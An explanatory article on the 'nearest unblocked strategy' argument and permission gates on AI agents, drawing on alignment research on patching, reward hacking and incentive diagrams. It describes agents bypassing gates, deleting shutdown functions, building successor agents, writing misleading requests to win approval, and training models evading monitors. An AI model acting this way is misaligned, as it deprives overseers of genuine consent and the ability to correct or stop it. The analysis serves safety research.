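# Nearest unblocked strategy and permission gates on AI agents

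## What a permission gate is and what "nearest unblocked strategy" means

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks by taking its own actions, such as running programs, sending messages, changing files and spending money. Most agents in use today are built on a large language model. People who deploy agents seldom want to permit every action in advance, but they can't forbid all the risky ones, since those are often the reason for having an agent. A common compromise is the permission gate, a rule that the agent may take certain actions only after a named person agrees. For example, a coding agent might be free to edit files but have to ask before it deletes a database.

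Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), made the nearest unblocked strategy argument in the mid-2010s, before these agents existed. Roughly, when designers forbid the action that a powerful system ranks highest, the system takes the best action still allowed, which is often very similar to the forbidden one. If this holds for permission gates, an agent that may not act without consent has reason to work on getting consent.

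### The parts of a gate

A gate has five parts: the gated actions, the approver (the person whose agreement the gate requires), the request, the answer, and the rule that links the answer to the action. NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval before an AI agent* (2026) describes an example. The agent runs inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment on a computer, and the gated action is connecting to any host (another machine on the network) that the sandbox's policy does not already list. When the agent tries to do this, the software blocks the connection and shows the operator the host, the port and the program that made the attempt. The operator then approves or denies the connection. An approval becomes part of the running policy and lasts through restarts until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox.

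So one approval covers every later connection to that host, including ones the operator never looked at. The approver's decision also depends on what the request contains. In NVIDIA's description, it consists of a few facts about the connection, with no space for the agent to argue for approval. Many requests are less restricted, and an agent that writes its own request can influence what the approver knows.

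A permission gate requires a yes because a yes is evidence that the approver wants the action. The strength of that evidence depends on how often she agrees to things she wants compared with things she doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the requests are for actions she wants, meaning she would endorse them if she knew everything relevant and nobody was pressing her. If she agrees to 90% of those requests and 10% of the rest, a yes raises the probability that she wants the action from 50% to 90%. If something pushes the 10% up to 80%, a yes raises the probability only to 53%. The agent still never acts without a yes, but the yes now provides almost no evidence that she wants the action.

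*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that users need permissions to have meaningful control over agents, but that conventional permission systems suit automated agents badly. Its remedy is to study which factors influence people's permission decisions and build those factors into a machine-learning system that manages permissions automatically. This makes sense only if people's decisions reflect stable preferences. It also replaces a person's actual approval with a prediction of it, which is less direct evidence of what the person wants.

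### Where a gate can sit

NVIDIA's gate is a software check that blocks the agent's attempt. Such checks are strong where they exist, but they exist in fewer places than one might suppose. As lecture slides from UT Austin put it, "Approval exists only where you build it." Their example is an automated grading pipeline that sends marks directly to the university's course software. The permission prompts in the agent's own settings never appear, because the pipeline isn't using one of the agent's tools, and nobody is at the keyboard to answer them anyway. The operating system can't tell a right grade from a wrong one. The slides recommend that the application itself require a sequence of intent, approval, recheck and receipt, where the receipt is a record that someone has checked against what actually happened, without relying on the agent's own account.

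Designers can also build the gate into training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward whatever earned more, so a trainer can subtract reward whenever the system acts without approval. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this kind of correction with a check at the moment of action. The check is stronger and takes effect immediately, but it takes more computation or reviewer time when the judgment needs a simulator or a human, whereas a change to the reward lets trainers reuse one judgment. Moving the gate into training is therefore tempting when the approver is human. Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge the tradeoff, calling their own method a soft correction and not a formal safety shield.

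Penalties also can't be the whole of the training. In the experiments of *RLVP* (2026), a system that received penalties and no reward for the outcome learned to do nothing and had zero success in every training run. The paper's rules for designers are therefore to let the reward for the outcome drive the task, and to pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action. A trained gate thus always comes with some other goal that the gated action might serve. The trainer also has to decide what counts as the compliant action, because crediting the system for getting a yes, rather than for asking, would directly reward it for obtaining approval.

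The last place is the agent's own motives. Training may leave the agent with a learned aim, such as "don't do this unless they agree", which operates even where no software checks and no trainer is scoring. The weak point is the agent's idea of agreement. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that has learned to be honest and to make as much money as possible, and that can find many new ways to make money. If its learned idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, some of those ways will probably fit its idea but be dishonest by our standard. The same reasoning should apply to a learned idea of consent, though the paper doesn't discuss that case.

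### Optimizers and their options

An optimizer is a system that searches a set of options for the one that scores highest on some measure. A navigation app is a simple optimizer that searches the routes from home to work for the one with the shortest travel time. Suppose the quickest route takes 20 minutes and passes the front of a primary school. The driver dislikes driving past children at that hour, so she tells the app to avoid that street. The app then offers a 21-minute route down the next street, past the school's back gate. This route scores well because it is nearly the same as the old one, and the app can still choose it because the driver banned only the street, although she wanted to avoid the children.

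A system's option set is all the actions it can identify and carry out. The app's option set is every route on its map, and a better map would include side roads that the driver never thought to rule out. An optimizer that can search more options is stronger, and an agent's option set grows as the agent becomes more capable.

### Yudkowsky's statement

Yudkowsky's version appears in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a wiki that he and others used to explain mathematics and alignment. Let X be the option that ranks highest under a system's decision criterion. The designers dislike X, so they add a penalty term P that they believe excludes everything in X. The system's next-best option may then be X', the one most similar to X that doesn't trigger P. X' is the nearest unblocked strategy. The entry is undated, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites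 it as a 2015 work, and the introduction to *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* dates the Arbital writing to about 2015 to 2017.

The system first picks the option with the highest utility U. After the change, it picks the option with the highest U + P, where P might be −100 for anything in the forbidden class and 0 for everything else. An option just outside the class keeps its old score, which was probably high because it reaches the same goal by much the same means. This requires a system that really is searching and a rich domain, meaning one with too many relevant options for anyone to list and check them all. An earlier draft of the entry, which used the name "Nearest Unblocked Neighbor" and survives in its edit history on LessWrong, clarified that the system has no hidden wish for the forbidden thing. Removing the top-ranked option simply promotes the one below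 it.

A patch, in this literature, is a specific prohibition or penalty that designers add after they see or foresee a specific bad behaviour. Yudkowsky's main example begins with an AI whose makers have successfully given it the goal of human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers are encouraged and add computing power, and giving people heroin becomes one of the AI's options. In the story, they catch the plan in time and impose a penalty of 100 units of utility whenever the AI gives heroin to humans. The AI gets slightly smarter and turns to cocaine. The programmers then penalise every drug on the schedule of prohibited drugs, and the AI starts to think about researching a new happiness drug that isn't on the list.

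The programmers now penalize the AI for forcibly administering any psychoactive drug, a category that takes some effort to define. The AI plans to build an external machine that will administer the heroin. When they extend the penalty to machines, the AI plans to pay humans to do it. Next they penalize any non-voluntary administration of drugs that produce happiness, whoever does it, and adjust the penalty so that the AI won't try to shut down the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals. The AI then plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to use heroin voluntarily.

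The penalty on non-voluntary dosing amounts to a permission gate, though the programmers didn't set out to build one. The gated action is giving someone the drug, and the person who would take it has to agree first. The advertising campaign complies with this rule. It tries to persuade people to agree because, once dosing them without their agreement was ruled out, persuasion was the best remaining way to produce the same brain states.

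The programmers penalise persuasion too, and the AI goes back to the landladies. All seems well until the AI becomes too capable for anyone to edit it against its will. It then notices that it could alter human brains to produce extreme quantities of their own opiates. In Arbital's general form, the penalty on round *i*, P*ᵢ*, turns the utility function U*ᵢ* into U*ᵢ*₊₁, whose best option looks acceptable until the option set next expands. Then a new best option appears, which makes the smallest adjustment needed to escape P*ᵢ*. Each patch in the story works for a while, and would look like a success to anyone who stopped watching before it failed.

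That story is invented, but a comment under *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on the same problem, describes a documented case. It quotes the computer scientist Douglas Lenat on his program Eurisko, which designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold back some tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko proposed using warships as the tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones at the rear. The tournament's directors changed the rules to slow the swap. Lenat said the changes created more loopholes than they closed, one of them a ship that sank itself when damaged so as not to slow the fleet. This is only his account, and the new trick wasn't a close copy of the old one, but it shows a search getting around a rule that people wrote specifically to stop it.

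Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied beneath the Arbital entry that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky, and for that reason doubted anyone would build such a system. Maximising something while using ad hoc penalties to rule out bad solutions "looks totally doomed" to him, so he expected sensible people to work on other designs. Yudkowsky suspected that those designs would turn out to be maximising something as well. Christiano seems to have been too hopeful about what people would build. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that keeps a running list of penalties for ways in which a model has gamed its reward. A language model is instructed to keep the list short by discarding any candidate that is a rewording or special case of an existing entry. Nobody has shown that the method is doomed at the strength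 of current systems. But under that instruction, the language model would treat a behaviour very similar to a penalised one as already covered, so whether the new behaviour is penalised depends on how broadly the judge reads the old entry.

### Bypass and engineered consent

Bypass is taking a gated action without asking. Another Arbital entry, *Patch resistance*, describes a series of bypasses. Designers write a shutdown function into an AI's code, and the AI deletes it. They penalise deleting the function, and the AI writes another that restarts the AI after the shutdown. They penalise continuing to run after a shutdown, and the AI builds a second agent to pursue its goals while it is technically off. The AI never tries to persuade the designers to give up the shutdown button. Bypass can also be unintentional. The grading pipeline in the UT Austin slides avoids the permission prompts, though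 no person or AI set out to avoid them.

Engineered consent is approval that results from the agent's influence and that the approver would not give if fully informed and free of pressure. Genuine consent is approval she would still give under those conditions. An agent can influence the approver and still get genuine consent, for example by pointing out a true and relevant fact that changes her mind, provided that the rest of the facts wouldn't change it back. Whether the agent said anything false doesn't settle the question either, since every line of a heroin advertisement could be accurate. Approval given out of carelessness, with no help from the agent, fits neither definition, although it is also poor evidence of what the approver wants.

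Designers can do a good deal to prevent bypass, at least for today's agents, because software can check the record to see whether approval came before the action. No record shows what the approver would have said with all the facts and no pressure. Even if designers close every way around the gate, the agent may still be free to manipulate the person who answers, so the main subject from here on is engineered consent more than bypass. The post on learning from patches raises this worry in its closing lines. In its example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, then breaks a blue one after its owners forbid breaking white ones. The hope is that the robot might learn from enough such patches not to break vases. The post then asks whether an AI could be taught in this way "without the AI simply learning 'Manipulate the human'".

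## How a blocked action is replaced by a close substitute

The nearest unblocked strategy argument rests on how an optimizer behaves when its highest-scoring option is blocked. Let S(a) be the score the optimizer gives to option a. It picks the option with the highest score from its option set A. If designers block a set of options B, it picks the highest-scoring option in A that is not in B. Blocking options does not change the scores of the others.

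Suppose the options are the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and each option's score is its own number. Options from 50 upward do harm, but the designers know only about the worst of them and block everything above 80. The block covers 20 of the 51 harmful options, so the optimizer switches from 100 to 80, the highest-scoring of the other 31. Even if the designers block every harmful option except 63, the optimizer picks 63.

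A penalty has the same effect as a block only if it exceeds the gap between the best penalized option and the best unpenalized one. With a penalty of 10 on everything above 80, an option worth 100 still scores 90, which beats 80, so the optimizer takes it. The penalty would have to exceed 20 to prevent this.

### When the substitute is close

This rule doesn't measure how similar two options are. The substitute in the example is close to the original choice only because the scores fall gradually from 100 downward. Suppose instead that the scores peak at option 90, which scores 100, and at option 20, which scores 85, and drop by 10 for every step away from either peak. If the designers block only option 90, the optimizer moves to option 89 or 91, which both score 90. If they block options 89, 90 and 91, the best options left near the original choice are 88 and 92, which score 80, so the optimizer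 jumps to option 20.

When an agent's highest-scoring option is blocked, it chooses a close substitute if options near the blocked one still score higher than the best distant alternative. A narrow block tends to produce a near-copy of the blocked action, and a broad one may produce something unfamiliar. The near-copy will probably do the same harm, but the designers at least know where to look for it. A distant substitute may be harmless, or it may do harm that nobody has considered.

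When a permission gate blocks an agent from taking an action without approval, the most similar option still open is to take the same action with approval, however the agent gets it. Dropping the action and doing something else is a much bigger change.

### What a stronger search does

Suppose 1% of the unblocked options are harmful and each of these outscores every harmless option. An optimizer that draws n options at random and takes the best will choose a harmful one if it draws any, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If another patch reduces the harmful share to 0.1%, the probability becomes 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

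| Options searched | Harmful sliver is 1% | Harmful sliver is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 99% |

The patch blocks nine-tenths of the harmful options, but an optimizer that searches ten times as many options is about as likely to find a harmful one as before. Tests of the weaker optimizer can also miss the remaining harm. If 1% of options are still harmful, someone who runs the ten-option search five times has about a 60% chance of seeing no harm.

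Real agents don't draw options at random. A good planner goes straight to the promising ones, so it is more likely to find the sliver than a random draw in the table. A system that never generates the kind of option in the sliver won't find it, however many draws it makes.

### Yudkowsky's three preconditions

Arbital gives three conditions under which Yudkowsky expects nearby substitutes to keep appearing. One is that the system must be searching, either by choosing actions for their consequences or in some other way that can lead it to a similar option when its preferred one is blocked. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it keeps sending the same signal even if someone disconnects the boiler. The search can be a poor one, though. Yudkowsky imagines an early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board because of some quirk in how it works. If its makers forbid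 that move, it may well move the queen to the left edge instead, because the quirk is still there.

The domain must also be rich, and his example of one that isn't is tic-tac-toe. Four winning lines run through the centre square, three through each corner and two through each side square. Anyone can check all nine squares and see that no other square is as useful as the centre, so banning the centre leaves no close substitute. Nobody can check every alternative to heroin, because too many chemicals and procedures have nearly the same effect on a brain.

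The remaining condition is that the designers can't specify exactly what they value. Chess is rich, and human players can't say exactly which moves are good, but chess programs don't need an endless series of patches because the rules define a win exactly. If someone forbids a strong program's best move, the program substitutes its next-best way of winning, which does no damage because winning is what its makers wanted.

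Arbital's case that human values are unlike checkmate starts from the word "poisonous", a single word for an extremely complicated boundary between molecules. "Do this, but not in some weird, worthless way" seems simple to people because their minds already sort worthless ways from good ones. That instruction would be enough, without any patches, if designers could put everything that "worthless" covers into the system. If they can't, a handful of patches won't supply what is missing. Language models weaken this argument somewhat, because they have learned from human writing roughly what people mean by such words. But a system can know what people mean and still choose its actions by some other score.

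A permission gate on a capable agent usually operates in a rich domain, because listing all the ways to influence a person is at least as hard as listing all the drugs. The gate also lacks an exact specification, because software can check whether a person said yes but not whether they genuinely consented. Whether the agent searches for a way around the gate depends on how its makers built and trained it.

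### Why a patch that holds today can fail later

Suppose that in the earlier example, with options numbered from 0 to 100, the designers correctly block 50 to 100. The optimizer picks 49, and every test confirms that it does no harm. Then the designers add computing power, and the option set grows to include 101 to 120. The block doesn't cover these, so the optimizer picks 120. A block on "everything from 50 up" would have covered the new options too, but the designers could write such a rule only because these options happen to come in order of harm, which drugs and sales pitches don't.

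This differs from a longer search of the same options. A longer search finds gaps that already existed during testing, so patient testers could have found them first. No test of the old system could have found option 120, because the old system couldn't produce it.

Arbital's entry on patch resistance concludes that anything designers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break badly at a much higher one. It attributes this to the complexity of what people value and to behaviours, such as avoiding shutdown, that help with almost any goal. A system therefore has a reason to find another route to these behaviours when one is blocked. Specifying the goal exactly doesn't remove this reason. A chess program with a perfect definition of winning still wins more games if nobody switches it off. Winning approval is much the same, since it helps with any goal that requires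 permission.

### What happens to things the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a related result about objectives that omit something people care about. In their model, a person's utility depends on L attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only J of them, where J < L. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so eventually increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. The robot keeps changing the world to maximize its objective.

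If this process settles, every attribute that the objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could still raise its score by reducing an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute the objective includes, so the process wouldn't yet have settled.

The lowest value might be tolerable, but the main theorem gives conditions under which the result is a disaster. First, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility must be compact, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimization eventually leaves the person with utility u or less, for any u (a lower u may need a lower floor), any choice of attributes in the objective, and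 any algorithm the robot uses. The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, the robot can pursue some incomplete objective to the limit while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and users' limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being. Suppose, using invented starting values, that revenue and quality begin at 3 each and the other two at about 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As the system shifts attention toward the two attributes in its objective, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5. Then it falls, and if no attribute can drop below zero, it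 ends at 14.1, with diversity and well-being both at zero. The floor at zero limits the damage here, which is why the theorem requires an omitted attribute that can fall a long way. Because early optimization raises utility, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the paper among works on limiting how hard a system optimizes.

A patch adds an attribute to the objective. The theorem holds whenever the number of attributes in the objective, J, is smaller than the total number, L, so patches don't remove the problem until they cover every attribute. The last one covered is likely to be the hardest to measure, which for a permission gate would be whether the approval is genuine.

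However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that repeated correction can work. If people keep updating the objective to include the attributes that matter most to them at the time, utility keeps improving until those attributes matter no more than the next most important one. This requires a robot that sacrifices omitted attributes only when it gains something by doing so, and that changes the world slowly compared with the pace of the updates. If a robot destroys things for no gain, the best policy is to switch it off immediately. They also note that the robot mustn't hinder people from changing its objective. An agent that manipulates its supervisor breaks that requirement.

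### Eurisko's two tournaments

The wargame program Eurisko, whose trick with fuel tenders led the organisers to change a rule, is a longer example of rules being patched and strategies replaced. Lenat's 1983 article *EURISKO* describes both national tournaments the program entered. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 parameters, most with around ten possible values, and a fleet could include up to 100 different ships. The game's designers had modelled the problem on a computer and concluded that about 20 enormous ships were best, and most entrants brought similar fleets.

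Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also included a tiny ship that no normal enemy could hit. If the battle went badly, that ship could hold the front line while the others withdrew for repairs, and the fight would effectively start again. The fleet won. The organisers then changed the rules to block Eurisko's tactics, for example by banning repairs to damaged ships, and Lenat writes that many of Eurisko's best designs became illegal or useless.

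In 1982, Eurisko won again with a fleet of mostly very fast ships with no armour. This is closer to the example with two peaks than to a near-copy, because the rule changes lowered one peak and the search moved to a distant one. But Eurisko's method of winning stayed the same. It kept its general rules of thumb, such as going nearly to the extreme on each design choice, and Lenat says it found loopholes and accidents in the rules rather than principles of naval design. Under one rule, a hit on the crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit removed only one person and had no effect.

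Lenat looked through Eurisko's work after every 12 hours or so of running, threw out rules he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%.

### Closing exploits while a model trains

Researchers can now observe the same process in language model training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a tiny model that could collect unearned reward by using intensifiers, words that add emphasis. A monitor flagged these words so that the trainers could subtract reward for them. The model settled on a very close substitute, "indeed", the one intensifier that the monitor didn't detect. The experimenters knew their monitors were incomplete, so the result shows what can happen in training when a monitor has a gap, not how often gaps occur.

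Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured what happens when trainers close the loophole a model has used most. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, using another language model to judge its answers. These judges sometimes accept junk, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" followed by nothing. For each of 14 kinds of junk, Lyu and colleagues calculated its "exposure" by multiplying how often the starting model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. This is similar to the harmful sliver calculation, except that an output counts only if the judge rewards it. In all 12 main runs where the model took up a loophole, it first took up the one with the highest exposure.

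They then repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one kind of junk. In two of these, the rule rejected the kind the model had used before. The model switched to a different kind after a delay of 10 training steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300. They checked for exploitation every 10 steps, so the delays lasted one or two checks. In the other two runs, the rule rejected the kind that the judge accepted most often, but the model had been using a different kind and kept using it.

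Exposure does not measure how closely the substitute resembles the blocked behaviour. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning exploit, the exploit with the second-highest exposure replaced it in one run. In the other run the replacement ranked third, because the judge accepted the second-ranked exploit only slightly more often than the model's ordinary answers. So for a system in training, the best guess at the next exploit seems to be a behaviour that already occurs often and earns high reward, whether or not it resembles the last one.

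Two other findings limit the substitution argument. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the model seldom earned reward honestly. Junk never took over on easy problems, even when it earned reward there too. Before the experimenters taught the model to produce junk, only 19 of about 175,000 responses fell into any of the 14 kinds, and without that teaching, the model did not start exploiting any loophole within 300 steps. Four runs with one small model don't establish how a larger one would behave.

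Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested a long series of patches instead of a single one. They trained a language model to write plans that score well in simulated regulatory systems, such as airline ticketing or drug patents. After each round of training, the software wrote a rule against every successful loophole and added it to the model's instructions. A plan that broke one of these rules earned nothing. In five of the systems, they extended the training from 10 rounds to 100, and new loopholes kept accumulating throughout. The scores peaked early, so the patches did limit the model. But the patches often prohibited the visible form of a trick and not its mechanism, and many later plans used the old mechanism in ways that complied with the patches' wording.

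Liu and colleagues also made the scoring penalties up to 20 times larger. The first loophole took longer to appear, but the model still found most of the loopholes that real regulators had once closed. The results need qualifying because another language model ran the simulations and judged the plans, and because the training gave a bonus to any plan that beat the best score so far, which encourages novelty. Liu and colleagues describe the results as evidence for a mechanism rather than a measurement of real damage.

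*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of language models, describes a case in which the developers appear to have run out of exploits to patch. In coding tasks, a model can pass the tests by recovering a leaked solution or downloading one. The developers had an agent look for such exploits in the training environments. It found many that they hadn't seen or covered, and they kept patching until it found no more in any environment.

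The table of search strengths suggests that if 500 random tries find no unblocked workaround, workarounds probably make up less than about 0.6% of the possible actions. A search of 5,000 tries could still find one even if their share is much smaller than that. Workarounds are also easier to rule out in a sealed coding environment than in most settings, because engineers control every file and network connection in it. They can control the software half of a permission gate in the same way, but not the approver.

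### The objection that nobody should build such a system

In a comment beneath the Arbital entry, Christiano says that maximising something with penalties attached looks doomed. He questions the argument's importance more than its logic. He reads difficulties like this one as evidence against giving a system an explicitly defined goal to pursue. When a researcher says that such a difficulty "is not a problem", he thinks they may mean that their systems won't work that way.

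Other alignment researchers have since developed the objection. Every procedure for evaluating plans makes mistakes. If an agent chooses the plan rated highest, it becomes more likely to choose an overrated one as it considers more plans. If all the plans are equally good, and the ratings err at random with a standard deviation of one point, the top-rated of 10 plans will look about 1.5 points better than it is. The top of 100 will look about 2.5 points better, and the top of 1,000 about 3.2. An agent that understands the procedure can do more damage by looking for plans that the procedure overrates. The same problems arise when the evaluation procedure is an approver who reads the agent's requests.

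On this view, a system with a cleverer evaluator still has one part working to defeat another. Proponents of this view advise against building agents that aim for a high rating. They respond to the objection that a maximiser would outcompete other agents by arguing that it wastes computing power protecting its evaluator from its own search.

Yudkowsky replied that the alternatives, by which he meant approval agents, would probably turn out to be maximisers too. Approval agents choose whatever action their overseer would rate highest, and he expected the resemblance to become clear once someone spelled out the design in more detail. He also agreed to edit the entry to say that the problem comes from choosing by consequences, or from maximising over a rich domain where nobody can encode the values precisely. So the two of them more or less agreed that systems of this kind would have the problem,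 and disagreed about whether the systems people build will be of this kind. The point about ratings favours Yudkowsky, at least for agents that really do search for the highest-rated action.

The objection applies less to training than to how an agent chooses its actions. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, training searches by sampling answers and reinforcing those that earn reward, so the model doesn't have to plan or compare anything. Trainers do subtract penalties from a reward and train the model to increase the total, which is close to the design Christiano expected nobody to use. An agent that never maximises anything when it acts could still learn in training to replace blocked actions with close substitutes. If trainers penalise acting without approval, and the model already has a way of asking that tends to get approval, training will strengthen it, whether it works by informing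 the approver or by wearing her down.

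## Why a consent requirement makes consent worth pursuing

Without a permission gate, a coding agent that would score highest by deleting a database deletes it. The opinion of the person responsible for the database has no effect on the agent's score. A gate makes the deletion depend on her answer, so anything that changes her answer also changes the score.

### The price of consent

Suppose, for illustration, that a gated action is worth 100 points to an agent and its best ungated alternative is worth 60. If the approver refuses, the agent takes the alternative and scores 40 points less than if she had agreed. It would therefore give up as much as 40 points to turn a certain refusal into a certain approval. When the chance of approval is p, the agent expects 60 + 40p points, so each 10-percentage-point increase in that chance is worth 4 points.

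The agent can send a plain, complete request, which the approver grants 30% of the time, for an expected score of 72. It can send a misleading request, which she grants 70% of the time, for an expected score of 83 after losing 5 points to prepare it. It can also bypass the gate. The designers catch half of all bypasses and deduct F points for each one they catch, but they can't undo the action, so the expected score is 100 − F/2.

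| Option | Fine of 20 | Fine of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 72 | 72 |
| Misleading request | 83 | 83 |
| Bypass | 90 | 70 |

With a fine of 20, the agent bypasses the gate. Once the fine exceeds 34, it switches to the misleading request. No fine on bypass, however large, makes the plain request the best option.

The higher fine also makes the problem harder to see. The designers used to catch half the violations, but now the record shows an approval before every gated action. Suppose the approver grants a complete request exactly when she genuinely consents, and would grant the misleading version in those cases too. Then 40 of the 70 approvals in every 100 misleading requests are engineered, meaning she would have refused a complete request.

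The misleading request raises the chance of approval by 40 percentage points, which is worth 16 points to the agent, so the agent prefers it to the plain request unless misleading the approver lowers its score by more than 16. The agent's choice would also change if approval were worth less to it. If the ungated alternative were worth 90 points, misleading the approver would gain the agent only 4 points and lose it 5. The agent therefore has the most reason to mislead when it rates the gated action far above anything it may do freely. It also has more reason when one approval covers every later use, as in NVIDIA's sandbox. If an agent expected to connect to a host ten times, at 40 points each, approval would be worth 400 points, and misleading the operator might still lose it only 5.

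The incentive to get consent can also lead an agent to do something good. For example, it might back up the database before asking to delete it, which would give the approver a real reason to agree. If the backup took 8 points off the agent's score and raised the chance of a yes to 60%, this approach would be worth 76 points, more than the plain request but less than the misleading one.

### The path from request to score

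The example needed numbers, but researchers can find this kind of incentive without them by drawing an influence diagram, a picture of a decision in which arrows run from causes to effects. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, a utility node for its score, and other nodes for whatever else matters. Decision analysts have long used such diagrams to improve their own choices. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used them in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* to work out what an agent has reason to observe and to influence.

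An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can change its score by influencing that variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains that the variable must be both useful and possible to control. In its example, a lecturer who wants good test results is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects results, so the lecturer has a control incentive on attendance. Illness among the students also affects results, but the decision doesn't affect illness, so the lecturer has no control incentive on it. An earlier definition didn't require that control be possible. Under that definition, a chess program had an incentive to control its opponent's immediate resignation even if it had no way to bring one about.

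Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove in *Agent Incentives* that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through X, to a utility node. Their main example is a system that recommends posts and scores points for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions.

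Suppose that, at a permission gate, the agent's decision is which request to send, and that it always takes the gated action after a yes and the alternative after a no. The request affects what the approver believes about the action, her belief affects whether she consents, and her consent determines which action the agent takes and therefore its score. Both her belief and her consent lie on this path, so the diagram admits an incentive to control each of them. If she has no other power over the agent, the arrow from her consent to the score exists only because of the gate. A penalty for bypassing the gate changes the value of a different path and leaves this one in place.

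"Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least some choice of numbers, so a missing path rules the incentive out, but a path shows only that it is possible. In the example, the agent's best option when the fine is 60 is the misleading request, worth 83. If the agent sent this request and still lost the 5 points, but the approver ended up believing what the plain request would have told her, her chance of agreeing would fall to 30% and the agent's score would fall to 67. Since 67 differs from 83, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on her belief.

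Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't show how strong an incentive is. It also doesn't show whether acting on the incentive would do harm, since an agent that corrects the approver's mistaken belief is also controlling what she believes. The test can also miss influence that doesn't improve the score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adopts a broader definition of an incentive to influence people, partly because the narrower one treats some influence as an accidental side effect. This omission matters less at a gate, where the approver's answer always affects the score.

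Limiting how far ahead the agent plans removes only some of the incentive. *MONA* (2025) applies the same test to a training method in which each action earns only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive on every later state and reward. An agent trained with MONA loses that incentive on later steps but keeps it on the current step, including on the approval. It would have no reason to spend weeks trying to make an approver more receptive, but it would still have a reason to write a persuasive request.

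### Why an incentive isn't a prediction

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that an agent may never act on an incentive, for reasons such as limited data, too little training, low capacity, or training that settles on a good strategy instead of the best one. An agent that never tried misleading requests in training may go on sending plain ones and scoring 72. Conversely, a language model may manipulate people because it learned to imitate manipulative writing, even if nothing in its objective rewards this. Carroll and colleagues therefore argue that designers should examine the whole training process as well as the objective.

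They also note that the incentive depends on how much power a system has to influence people. In the 100/60 example, suppose a weak agent's misleading request raises the chance of approval only from 30% to 40%. The agent gains an expected 4 points but loses 5, so it does better with the plain request. The misleading request becomes the better choice once it raises the chance above 42.5%. An agent's best choice can therefore change from honest to misleading because the agent has become more persuasive, even if the gate, the fine and the price of consent stay the same. Tests on the weaker agent would show only plain requests.

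An incentive also differs from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that intention concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, whereas a control incentive concerns whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over the variable. An agent that learned a persuasive style in training may not intend to influence anyone, but the approver's yes is poor evidence either way.

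### Incentives to manipulate the people in charge

An approver can refuse a particular action, but the people who run a system can usually change it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) asks how to build a system that accepts such corrections. It calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Among other things, a corrigible system must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, although Soares and colleagues think most possible goals would give it an incentive to do so.

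Suppose a system maximizes a measure U, but its programmers meant it to maximize a different measure, U*. If they find out, they will replace U, and the system will achieve less of U. The system therefore achieves more of U if the programmers keep believing that U and U* are the same.

Soares and colleagues object to penalizing deception and manipulation because, as in the heroin story, the system would search for ways around the penalty. They consider the search a design failure even if it never finds anything, since the programmers have built something that would harm them if the search succeeded. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread. The same objection would apply to a penalty on misleading requests in the 100/60 example, because the system could still gain the 40 points with any request outside the designers'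 definition of misleading.

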